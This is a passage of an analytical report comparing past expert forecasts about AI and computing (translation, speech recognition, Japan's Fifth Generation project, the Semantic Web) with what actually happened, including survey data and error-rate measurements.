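### How the dates turned out

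The table compares ten of the forecasts with what happened. "Too early" means that the panel's date came before the task was solved, and "too late" means that it came after. The error is the time between the predicted date and the first working system, because the 1973 panel dated prototypes. This measure favours the RAND and IBM panels, which mostly had a later stage in mind.

| Task | Panel and forecast | First working system | Common use | Error |
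|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching legal information | RAND, 1974–1979 | 1973 | 1980s | 1 to 6 years too late |
| Central data store with wide access | RAND, 1975–1983 | 1972 | 1980s, among professionals | 3 to 11 years too late |
| Direct link from stores to banks | RAND, 1974–1979 | 1974 | About 1990 | About right |
| Translation with correct grammar | RAND, 1974–1979 | 2016 | Late 2010s | 37 to 42 years too early |
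| Scoring above 150 on an IQ test | RAND, 1990 | 2023 at the earliest | 2023 at the earliest | At least 33 years too early |
| Text editing, proofreading and office mail | IBM, by 1985 | Late 1970s | Late 1980s | About right |
| Identifying people | AI specialists, late 1970s | Fingerprints about 1980, faces 2014 | Fingerprints 1980s, faces late 2010s | About right for fingerprints, 35 years too early for faces |
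| Learning and playing many games | AI specialists, 1980 | 2017, in part | No clear date | At least 37 years too early |
| Tutoring almost like a teacher | AI specialists, early 1980s | 2023 at the earliest | Mid-2020s at the earliest | About 40 years too early |
| Typing speech as well as a typist | AI specialists, mid-1980s | 2017, by Microsoft's claim | Not for most text | About 32 years too early |

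The first three outcomes are fairly easy to date. Lexis, a service that searches the full text of American court decisions, went on sale in 1973, and large law firms were using it routinely in the 1980s. Lockheed opened Dialog, which searched collections of abstracts, to paying customers in 1972. If "wide access" means access for the general public, however, it came with the web in the 1990s, more than ten years later than forecast. In 1974 a savings bank in Lincoln, Nebraska, installed terminals in supermarkets and linked them to its own computer. Ordinary shops did not routinely check cards electronically until about 1990.

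Office software came into use gradually. Word processors with spelling checkers were on sale by the end of the 1970s, and about ten years later most large offices had them, along with internal electronic mail. Wylie's date of 1985 falls between those two points.

Grammatical machine translation can be dated to 2016, when Google began using a neural system whose sentences were usually grammatical even when they were wrong. Someone willing to accept Babel Fish's rough output could choose 1997 instead, which cuts the error to about twenty years. Both dates are later than the panel allowed for, since by the 1.8 rule it would have been 90% sure of grammatical translation by some year between 1982 and 1991. ALPAC had examined actual output by 1966 and was far less hopeful.

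The date for the IQ test is more debatable. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. A strict judge would choose a later year, because the training data may have included similar questions and this version could not process diagrams. RAND's panel did better here than on translation. The panel had expected the task to take 26 years, and it took at least 59, more than twice as long.

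The same forecast covered fingerprint and face recognition, which computers achieved decades apart. By about 1980 the FBI was searching some of its fingerprint files by computer, and police forces bought similar systems during the 1980s. Faces are harder to match because their appearance varies with light, angle and age. Facebook's DeepFace came close to human accuracy on a standard set of photographs in 2014, and phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face became common a few years later.

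AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 by playing against itself. It meets only part of the 1973 description, because programmers supplied each game's rules in code and it couldn't have played bridge or Scrabble, in which players hide their cards or tiles. The earliest reasonable date for the tutor is 2023, when the education charity Khan Academy launched one based on the language model GPT-4. It could respond to unexpected questions in most school subjects, but whether it taught almost as well as a teacher is debatable.

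Two other products from the 1973 list show how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on its wording. From 1996, callers to the stockbroker Charles Schwab could get share prices by saying a company's name, about sixteen years after the date forecast for the catalogue program. The diagnosis program looks like a success if handling one complaint is enough. In 1972 doctors in Leeds reported that a computer had diagnosed acute abdominal pain more accurately than their senior colleagues, using findings that the doctors had entered. But clinics still don't rely on a program that could replace a doctor's judgement across medicine.

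The specialists were no more accurate than RAND's mixed panels. RAND expected grammatical translation in ten to fifteen years, and it took 52, between three and a half and five times as long. The AI specialists expected dictation at a typist's standard in about twelve years, and it took 44, about four times as long. They expected a good tutor in about nine years, and that took at least 50, more than five times as long. These are too few tasks to show that expertise makes forecasts worse, but they give no sign that it helped.

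The table also cannot give a success rate, because its ten tasks are not a random sample of the more than one hundred. It does show that the same experts did well on software that only had to store, find or transmit information people typed in, but could be decades out on software that had to make sense of ordinary language, speech or pictures.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government set out to build these same abilities in the 1980s. Its Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 at a new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and cost the government roughly $400 million. The aims its planning committee published in 1981 included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would get 90% of the work right and leave the rest to people. The committee also planned a typewriter that took dictation, and knowledge bases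 with tens of thousands of rules and about a hundred million items of data, which users could question in ordinary language.

Under the technical plan, programmers would express knowledge as logical facts and rules, and the computer would derive new facts from them one step at a time. For example, if the rules state that every whale is a mammal and every mammal breathes air, one step gives the conclusion that every whale breathes air. Computers of the time could perform perhaps tens of thousands of these steps a second. ICOT wanted at least a hundred million, and planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on the same problem at once.

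By 1992 ICOT had largely built this machine. The largest prototype had 512 processors, and ICOT had also written an operating system and a programming language for it. The demonstration programs included one that reasoned about legal cases, one that compared proteins and one that played Go, but no general translator or dictation typewriter. The project also had not produced a knowledge base that ordinary people could consult on any subject.

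Fuchi did not regard the project as a failure. He told reporters in 1992 that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the start, and he and his colleagues judged it by the parallel computer and its software. His complaint had some basis, since the working programme did concentrate on the machine, and some foreign commentators had written as if Japan were about to build a thinking computer. Muehlhauser concludes from histories of the field that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems rather than human-level AI. But the target of a 100,000-word translator came from the Japanese committee's own plan.

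Like the 1973 survey, the plan wrongly assumed that the hard part of understanding language was drawing conclusions quickly enough. ICOT made this much faster, but people still had to write down the facts and rules, and nobody could write down enough of them for everyday language. The systems that eventually translated general text well learned from examples instead. If Google's 2016 system is a fair match for the translation target, other people reached the ten-year goal after about 34 years, using a different method.

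## Speech recognition forecasts from 1969 to 2021

Both the AI specialists of 1973 and the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project expected a typewriter that takes dictation. In 1969, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away". Pierce had chaired ALPAC, the committee that criticised machine translation in 1966. His comment appeared in the abstract of "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which is reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021). The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had been more hopeful in 1960, when he estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM.

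Pierce thought that people hear much less than they believe and guess the rest from what the conversation is about. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises one of his examples, a noisy train on which native speakers of English can follow a conversation that foreigners with fluent English cannot. Pierce inferred that a machine could take general dictation only if it had "an intelligence and a knowledge of language" like a native speaker's. Bar-Hillel had made much the same argument about translation.

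Pierce also disliked the way the field worked. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010) recounts that Pierce compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his view, they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from the failure. Speech recognisers of the time got about 95% of words right, but only with small vocabularies and few speakers, and Pierce saw no economic use for them.

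Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years. Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report, because most American companies and universities either left the field or worked only on small problems, such as recognising single words from one known speaker.

Pierce gave no date, so nobody can score his forecast exactly, but he was right that general dictation was far away. His implied advice that engineers should wait until scientists understood speech better now looks weaker, because the progress Liberman describes came from decades of small engineering improvements.

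### ARPA's five-year targets

In 1971 a study group for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) recommended a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech, meaning sentences spoken without pauses between words. The group set numerical targets. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares them with the results of Harpy, a system that his team at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in September 1976.

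| | Target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Five |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Permitted sentences | Artificial grammar, one narrow task | Artificial grammar, document retrieval |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computer instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million |

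Harpy met every target in the table and beat some of them easily, except for "many", which is too vague to judge. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

Harpy stored every sentence a user was allowed to say in a single network, which the researchers compiled beforehand. Each path was one pronunciation of one sentence. The program divided a recording into short segments and compared each with stored examples of the speaker's sounds. After each segment, it kept only the best path so far and its close rivals. This saved a great deal of computing because the program never had to go back and start again.

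The network also explains why Harpy did not lead to a product. It contained only sentences from one task, so a user who asked for something else, or phrased a request unexpectedly, could not get the right answer. The grammar also made recognition much easier, because only about 33 of the 1,011 words could come next at a typical point in a sentence. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, misunderstood 16% of sentences with a simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one, using the same vocabulary.

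Other conditions were hard to meet outside a laboratory. When recognising strings of digits, Harpy had an error rate of 2% after adjusting to the speaker, 7% without that adjustment, and up to 11% over a telephone. Typing a request was also quicker and cheaper than speaking it. Harpy cost about $5 per sentence to run, and it took several minutes to process a five-second request because its computer performed well under a million instructions a second.

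The study group had therefore forecast well what a laboratory could demonstrate, but its targets did not describe a product that people wanted to buy. According to Moore's timeline, Dennis Klatt of MIT, who reviewed the programme in 1977, objected that after five years of generous funding the best system, Harpy, was "a one-man-year Ph.D. thesis". ARPA did not start another large speech programme until the mid-1980s.

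Carnegie Mellon's most important idea in those years probably came from a less successful system, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in April 1974. Dragon was the first connected-speech system to use what researchers now call a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats each word as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of its sounds, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next and for the sounds each state produces. The recogniser then looks for the word sequence most likely to have produced the recording.

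Dragon got at least one word wrong in 51% of sentences, compared with 69% for the university's previous system, but it was five to ten times slower. Harpy's designers kept Dragon's network and dropped its transition probabilities. Within about ten years, hidden Markov models became the standard method. Baker and his wife Janet later founded the company, also called Dragon, that made NaturallySpeaking.

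### Word error rate

At IBM, Fred Jelinek had been working on general dictation since 1972, also with statistical methods. His group compared different programs on the same recordings and scored them automatically. When ARPA, by then called DARPA, returned to speech research in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne made competing research groups do the same. Liberman thinks the original purpose was mainly to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid the glamour and deceit that Pierce had complained about.

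The usual score is the word error rate. It compares the program's output with a correct transcript:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose somebody says "the meeting starts at nine on Monday" and the program types "the meeting starts nine on a Sunday". It left out "at", added "a" and replaced "Monday", which makes three errors in seven words, or an error rate of 43%.

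The formula gives the harmless missing "at" the same weight as "Sunday", which could make somebody miss the meeting. One transcript can therefore be much more useful than another with the same error rate. The rate also depends on the recording, so a rate measured on clear speech is a poor guide to the rate for a noisy meeting.

In 1997 the best systems had an error rate of about 43% on telephone conversations, while people transcribing similar conversations had an error rate of about 4%. Programs did much better on text read aloud in a quiet room, but their error rates were still often ten times those of people. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, adds that even minor noise could make results much worse.

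Specialists disagreed about how to close this gap. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson introduces two papers predicting that gradual improvements would bring programs up to human level. He disagrees with both, arguing that the field needed a revolution in its thinking.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

In December 1997, the British speech researcher Roger Moore ran the first of the ASRU surveys of his colleagues' forecasts. Dragon and IBM had both launched continuous dictation programs that year. Attendees received twelve statements and wrote beside each the year they thought it would become true, or an X for "never". *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that 45% of the 180 attendees returned the form.

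The organisers found the answers surprisingly negative. After a lively discussion of how funding agencies might react, those present agreed not to publish them, and the results appeared only in 2005, alongside those of the second survey. This is a rare documented case of experts withholding a pessimistic forecast from their funders. Anyone who collected published forecasts before 2005 would have missed it and formed too optimistic a view of the field.

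Moore repeated the twelve statements every six years and added others, for a total of thirty by 2015. The table gives the combined results that Moore and Marxer reported for the original twelve.

| Survey | Respondents | Overall median | Lead time | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 years | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 years | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 years | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 years | 17% |
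| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 years | 2% |

The median date became eighteen years later between the 1997 and 2009 surveys, which were twelve years apart. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future was generally "no nearer than it has been in the past". One respondent had foreseen this in 1997, answering "in 10 years" to every statement and adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. The 2009 survey also found no link between respondents' optimism and their years in the field.

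The medians in the 2005 paper are more reliable than the averages because a few people gave absurd dates. Moore reported that the average forecast for automatic television captions had fallen from thirty years away in 1997 to fifteen in 2003. But one person in 1997 had answered 3001, which raised the average of some 75 dated answers by about 13 years. Over the same period, the median moved later, from 2010 to 2012. The 2023 paper lists the lead time of the 1997 captioning forecast as 3 years, but its own dates give 13.

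### How much the 2021 survey can show

The "never" answers almost disappeared in 2021, which fits Moore and Marxer's description of the results as a dramatic increase in optimism. But the overall median date moved from 2025 to 2030, and the lead time shrank by only one year.

The sample is also very small, with only 21 respondents, so each person accounts for almost five percentage points. Even if none of them answers "never", up to about one in seven people in the whole community could still give that answer. The medians are similarly imprecise. If the respondents were a random sample, the community's median could plausibly lie anywhere between the sixth-earliest and the sixth-latest answers.

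The share of respondents who thought speech research would always be needed fell from 58% in 2015 to 14% (three people) in 2021. Random sampling alone would almost never produce so large a fall if opinion had not changed since 2015. But the 2021 respondents were not a random sample. The workshop took place online, with many attendees, and the organisers had trouble getting anyone to answer.

Of those who responded, 62% put their names to their views, compared with 11% in 2015. Moore and Marxer take this as a sign that respondents answered diligently. It could equally mean that the survey attracted confident people, or that people who signed their answers were reluctant to look like pessimists. The fall in "never" answers probably reflects a real change of mind, since it had already begun in 2015, but the size of the change is uncertain.

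### The forecasts compared with what happened

The next table gives the median dates for eight of the original statements. Several outcomes depend on how strictly one reads the wording.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | By about 2010 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | Late 2010s |
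| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | Early 2020s for new cars, if a linked phone counts |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 | Has not happened |
| Television captions are automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Partly |
| Software transcribes courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | Partly, with human editors |
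| Software is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 | 2017 to 2022 for clear speech |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 | Probably the mid-2020s |

Most new PCs already included dictation when many respondents still placed this in the future. IBM announced in 1998 that it would put its ViaVoice program on some home computers, but such offers never reached half the market. Microsoft then built dictation into Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007. Some buyers stayed with Windows XP for a year or two, but by about 2010 nearly all new PCs came with Vista or its successor. The 1997 median was therefore about ten years too early, the 2003 median was about right, and the 2009 median was about five years too late. In 2015 respondents still gave 2016, although most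 new PCs had included dictation for at least five years.

As specialists, they almost certainly knew what Windows contained. They probably read "have dictation on them" as "have dictation that people use". In the 1997 discussion, many were sure that the software would be on most PCs and doubted only how many owners would use it. The dictation in Vista also worked in only a few major languages. Even so, the statement is only about whether the software is present.

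The same thing happened with a statement about translating telephones, which the organisers took from books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Skype began translating spoken calls in December 2014 and opened the service to anyone in May 2015. Seven months later, the median forecast for phones that let two people talk without a common language was 2035, and no respondent thought it would never happen. The respondents presumably wanted better translation than Skype's.

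Kurzweil's own dates allow a comparison between one confident forecaster and a group of specialists.

| Statement | Kurzweil | ASRU 2003 | ASRU 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People dictate most text | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 | Not by October 2026 |
| Phones translate between speakers | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 | 2015, roughly |
| Phones answer calls and ask what they are about | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 | 2018 on some phones |
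| Pocket listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 | 2019, as a phone app |
| Most interaction with computers is by speech and gesture | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 | Not by October 2026 |

Kurzweil was far too early on the two statements about what most people would do, but closer on what phones would be able to do. For the listening machines, his date and the specialists' were both about right. For translating phones, he was at least five years too early, and the 2003 respondents were fifteen years too late. Neither side was more accurate overall, but the specialists were right to doubt that people would stop typing. According to Moore and Marxer, a common theme in the 2015 comments was that people might not use speech technology, even where it worked, because something else was quicker or more private.

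Flight booking is the clearest example of a forecast that could be wrong even if the respondent predicted the technology correctly. In 1997, when it seemed a natural use for speech recognition over the telephone, the median forecast was 2007 and only 5% of respondents answered "never". By 2015 the median was 2032 and 41% answered "never". Recognition had improved a great deal in the meantime, but passengers were booking on websites.

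Respondents overestimated the wait most for the ten-minute telephone conversation. In the first three surveys, the median forecast was 2050, and about a third answered "never". In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, which could telephone a restaurant and book a table without the person who answered noticing that it was a machine, but it could only talk about narrow subjects for a minute or so. Language models later removed the limit on subjects. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted by text for five minutes judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of conversations when researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Ten minutes by telephone is a harder test, so dating the solution to the mid-2020s is an estimate, but 2050 now looks about 25 years too late.

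Forecasts about mobile phones were more accurate. The median forecasts in 2009 were 2019 for speech recognition on all mobile devices and 2020 for using a phone to control household appliances by voice. Both became ordinary smartphone features during the 2010s, although speech recognition never reached every mobile device. The respondents were looking only ten or eleven years ahead, and they made these forecasts two years before Apple launched its assistant Siri.

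### The method that 41% thought permanent

In 2003 the organisers added a statement that most speech recognition systems would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models, one of the researchers' own tools. The median answer for when this would happen was 2040, and 41% of respondents said it never would. For n-grams, the standard way of predicting the next word from the previous few, the median was 2100 and 47% said "never".

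| Survey | Hidden Markov models | "Never" | N-grams | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2040 | 41% | 2100 | 47% |
| 2009 | 2033 | 29% | 2045 | 35% |
| 2015 | 2025 | 9% | 2030 | 9% |
| 2021 | 2025 | 0% | 2030 | 0% |

They had good reason to be confident, because error rates had been falling for years and nothing else worked as well. In 1996 Jelinek had written that hidden Markov models were quite probably "like the wheel", a design nobody would need to replace. Klatt had said privately in 1987 that he did not expect neural networks to lead anywhere. Church (2011) points out in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that hidden Markov models, like n-grams, are approximations that capture many of the patterns in language but miss some longer ones. Engineers kept them because attempts to handle the rare cases usually made the common ones worse.

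Also in 1996, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan warned that pursuing only what lowered the word error rate often suppressed new ideas, because new methods usually start out worse than mature ones. At the 2003 workshop, the organisers asked a panel whether anything was fundamentally wrong with hidden Markov models.

The replacement came in two stages. Between about 2009 and 2012, several groups kept the hidden Markov model but used neural networks with many layers for the hardest part, estimating how well each sound fitted each hidden state. Error rates fell sharply. From about 2014, other systems dropped the model and trained a single network to turn sound directly into text. Most new systems worked this way by the early 2020s. The 2003 median was therefore nearly twenty years too late, and the 41% who answered "never" were wrong.

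This mistake may have affected the other forecasts, because somebody who expects to use the same method for decades will also expect progress to continue at the same pace. The 2009 survey, which had the longest lead time and the most "never" answers, took place just as the first neural results were appearing. By 2015 the respondents had seen the new method work, and the median date for human-level accuracy had moved from 2035 to 2030.

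### Has software matched human transcribers?

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had reached human parity in conversational speech recognition on a standard test set of recorded telephone calls. On Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, the system and professional transcribers both had a word error rate of 5.9%. On CallHome, which has calls between friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 11.1% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

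Five months later IBM measured human accuracy more carefully. Its best transcriber, whose work a second person checked, had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so by this measure the software was close to human accuracy on the easier Switchboard calls but well behind on the harder CallHome ones. Switchboard also favoured the software because most of the speakers in its test set appeared in the training recordings too. In August 2017 Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard and repeated its claim.

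The 2016 and 2017 results are strong evidence about one kind of recording, but much weaker evidence about transcription in general. Respondents in 2015 had already noted that some companies claimed human-level results on particular tasks, and evidently did not consider that enough. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers avoided relying on such narrow results by specifying a variety of accents and a noisy environment.

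OpenAI's Whisper (2022) worked on a much wider range of speech. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet and tested it on collections it had not trained on. On a sample of 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, four professional transcription services that used no software were a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A fifth, whose staff corrected a machine's draft, was just over one point more accurate. Whisper was therefore close to matching an ordinary professional, though the sample was small.

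Accents still caused errors. In 2023, researchers in Edinburgh published a collection of conversations between English speakers from many countries. Whisper's error rate on it was nearly 20%, compared with under 3% on clear recordings of people reading in American English.

Speech recognisers have improved since then, but they make far more errors on difficult recordings than on easy ones. In July 2025 the chip company Nvidia released Canary-Qwen, which then had the lowest average error rate on a public ranking of English recognisers. The table gives its approximate scores.

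| Recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks read clearly | 2% |
| Business meetings, with a headset for each speaker | 10% |
| Company earnings calls from many countries, with varied accents | 10% |
| Audiobooks with noise as loud as the voice | 10% |
| Audiobooks with noise clearly louder than the voice | 31% |

People also mishear speech in noise, so a high error rate alone does not prove that software is worse than people. In 2024, Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared software with human listeners using British English sentences. The latest version of Whisper recognised the sentences better than the listeners in most of the noisy conditions, and about as well in recorded pub noise. People therefore no longer have a clear advantage in noise when one person speaks at a time.

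Conversations between several speakers are harder to transcribe because the software must also work out who said what. In a 2025 competition on conversations in eleven languages, the best system had an error rate of about 10% when the organisers supplied the times at which each person spoke. The best result without that information was about 17%, although this figure also counts words attributed to the wrong speaker.

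Software can also make errors that a person would not. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of short recordings contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. These errors barely change the average word error rate, but they matter a great deal in a court or a hospital.

Whether the 1997 respondents were right depends on which of these recordings the statement covers. It mentions an average individual transcriber and no special conditions, so ordinary clear speech seems the fairest reading. Software matched people on such speech sometime between 2017, when Microsoft repeated its claim, and 2022, when Whisper came close on more varied recordings. The 1997 median of 2020 falls in that range. The later medians of 2030 and 2035 were eight to eighteen years too late, although the people who gave them knew more. If the statement also covers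 several people talking over each other in a noisy room, 2030 may still prove the better forecast.

The 1997 group may also have been lucky. Their forecasts for human-level accuracy ranged from 1997 to 3001, and respondents in all the surveys favoured round years such as 2020. The 1997 group also expected dictation on most new PCs by 2000 and voice control in most cars by 2007, and both forecasts were at least ten years too early.

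## Data linking and the Semantic Web

Progress in speech recognition depended mainly on the engineers who built the recognisers. Linking data from different sources also depends on the people who hold the data, because they decide what to record, what to name it and whether to share it.

Data linking covers two tasks. The first, record linkage, is deciding whether records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. The second, publishing linked data, is putting facts on the web in a form that lets a program follow links from one fact to another, as people follow links between pages. Researchers in Canada were already linking birth and marriage records by computer in 1959, but linked data on the web hardly existed when its proponents began forecasting its spread around 2001.

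### Why two customer records are hard to link

Suppose a shop in New York State sends its customers balloons on their birthdays and hires another firm to deliver them. Each business has a customer record:

| | Shop | Delivery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Elizabeth Cook | Liz Cooke |
| Date of birth | 03/05/1961 | 05/03/1961 |
| Address | PO Box 212, Ithaca | 14 Mill Lane, Ithaca |
| Code | Zip code 14850 | Postal code 14850 |

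Most people would guess that this is one woman. Liz is short for Elizabeth, somebody may have misspelt Cook, and one clerk may have written the month first and the other the day. But there could be two women, born two months apart.

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a theory of how to weigh such evidence. For each field, let $m$ be the chance that the entries agree if the records belong to the same person, and $u$ the chance that they agree if the records belong to different people. If the fields are independent of each other and all of them agree, then

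$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{m_1}{u_1}\times\frac{m_2}{u_2}\times\cdots$$

A field that disagrees contributes $(1-m)/(1-u)$ instead.

As an invented example, suppose both databases cover the same 10,000 people, so the odds that a random pair of records belongs to one person are about 1 to 10,000. If the code agrees for 90% of true matches and 1% of other pairs, agreement on the code multiplies those odds by 90. If the date of birth agrees for 90% of true matches and one in 20,000 other pairs, agreement on the date multiplies them by a further 18,000. When a pair has the same code and the two dates are really the same, the odds become 162 to 1 in favour of a match. If the dates are different, the date instead multiplies the odds by about 0.1, leaving them at about 1,100 to 1 against. The result therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how two clerks write dates.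 In Fellegi and Sunter's method, a person reviews doubtful cases.

If the businesses publish the two tables as linked data, somebody also has to specify, in a form that programs can use, that "zip code" and "postal code" mean the same thing but the two "address" fields do not. The shop's field gives the billing address, which may be a post office box, while the delivery firm's gives the place to deliver the balloons. Neither business gains much by specifying how the fields correspond.

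### What Berners-Lee and his colleagues proposed

In May 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and two other computer scientists described a solution in the magazine *Scientific American*. Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, in *The Semantic Web*, proposed adding a layer of machine-readable facts to ordinary web pages. With the balloon records, it would work roughly like this:

1. Every concept gets its own web address. "Mailing address" and "street address" have different ones, so a program cannot confuse them.
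2. The shop states each fact as a triple, similar to the subject, verb and object of a short sentence, such as "customer 17", "has mailing address", "PO Box 212".
3. A published file, which they called an ontology, defines how the terms are related. It might state that one business's zip code is equivalent to the other's postal code.
4. Rules in the ontology let a program derive facts that nobody entered. From an address in Ithaca it can work out that the customer lives in New York State.

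Their article opens with a story about what this would make possible. A woman called Lucy tells her software agent that her mother needs physical therapy. The agent finds well-rated clinics within twenty miles that her mother's insurance covers, then compares their free appointments with Lucy's and her brother's calendars. It can do this because each clinic's office manager has used ordinary software to add the necessary facts to the clinic's website.

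The paper emphasised that none of this required a computer as intelligent as HAL in the film *2001*. Like the Fifth Generation's knowledge bases, the plan relied on people writing down facts and rules, but it divided the work among everyone with a website.

### What proponents forecast

Berners-Lee was cautious about dates. According to Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, he said in 1995 that he hadn't "the faintest idea" where the Web would be in five years. The 2001 article predicts "significant new functionality" but dates it only to "the near future", which is too vague to score.

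One of his co-authors, James Hendler, was bolder in *Agents and the Semantic Web* (2001). The paper describes a speaker who thought that agents able to carry out complex tasks on the web were a distant "science fiction vision". Hendler found this "far too pessimistic" and predicted that "virtually every company, university, government agency or ad hoc interest group" would, "in the next few years", want its web resources linked to ontologies. This is only a forecast of what organisations would want. Hendler also had a stake in it, since he ran research on software agents at DARPA, which was funding the tools.

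Other proponents thought the Semantic Web was spreading as the Web had, from physicists to other academics, then to small firms and finally to big business. *Is SW Research?* (Herman, 2004), a talk by an official of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Web's standards body, placed the Semantic Web at the small-firm stage and "moving to" big business. *Semantic Web Taking Hold* (Haley, 2004) reports that Berners-Lee made the same comparison that December and was not worried about the pace.

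The most precise forecasts came in 2007 from the research firm Gartner. *Semantic Web Adoption* (Herman, 2007) quotes them on a slide. Gartner predicted that by 2012 "80% of public Web sites will use some level of semantic hypertext", and that by 2017 "the majority of Web pages" would contain some.

In *The Semantic Web Vision*, Cardoso (2007) wrote that mainstream adoption was "still five to ten years away". He also surveyed 627 people about their plans. About a quarter said their organisations were already installing systems that used ontologies, and another 46% expected to have one running within two years. However, he found most of them through mailing lists, several of which were about the Semantic Web, and two-thirds worked only in universities. Their answers show that enthusiasts intended to build such systems, but are little evidence of what ordinary companies would do.

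### The sceptics' case

One of two recurring objections was that publishers had no reason to describe their data for programs. Hendler himself conceded this, calling it a "chicken and egg problem", since publishers would not describe their data until useful programs existed, and nobody would write those programs without data for them to use.

The other objection was that publishers would never agree on terms. In a 2001 essay summarised in Anderson and Rainie's *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (2010), the writer Cory Doctorow argued that people are too lazy to describe their data, often lie about it, and can describe the same thing in more than one way. In 2003 the internet writer Clay Shirky added that most real data does not fit into neat logical deductions, and that the scheme needed "too much coordination and too much energy".

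Berners-Lee and his colleagues proposed to solve the problem of terms with ontologies, which could state which terms were equivalent. But the work grows quickly with the number of vocabularies. A hundred independent vocabularies form 4,950 pairs, and somebody has to check each pair that a program might need to combine. If everyone maps their terms to one shared vocabulary instead, a hundred mappings are enough, but then the publishers have to agree on that vocabulary.

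A third complaint came from people who had looked for working examples. After a web conference in May 2004, the programming site Cafe con Leche (2004) dismissed the W3C's version of the Semantic Web as "hype" and expected no practical impact "for the foreseeable future". Its reviewer had looked up the code behind the impressive case studies and found it disappointing.

### The 2010 survey

In December 2009 and January 2010, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 895 people to choose between two statements about 2020. The optimistic one was that the Semantic Web would "have been achieved to a significant degree" and have "clearly made a difference" to average users. The pessimistic one was that it would not be "as fully effective as its creators hoped" and that average users would not have noticed much difference. Anderson and Rainie report that 47% chose the pessimistic statement,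 41% the optimistic one, and 12% neither.

Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* (2010) also gives shares of 52% and 38%, which match those of a subgroup of 371 longtime experts who had regularly taken part in earlier surveys. Subtracting this subgroup from the total leaves 524 respondents who were almost evenly divided, with about 43% on each side. The more experienced forecasters were therefore somewhat more sceptical.

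The organisers originally found their experts by searching documents from 1990 to 1995 for people who had made predictions about the internet, and they added others with a prominent role in it. Further respondents came through Pew's mailing list, Twitter, Facebook and invitations from other experts. Some respondents knew little about this subject, and one anonymous answer published by Elon University reads, in full, "I have no idea what it is." Anderson and Rainie warn that the results apply only to the people who answered.

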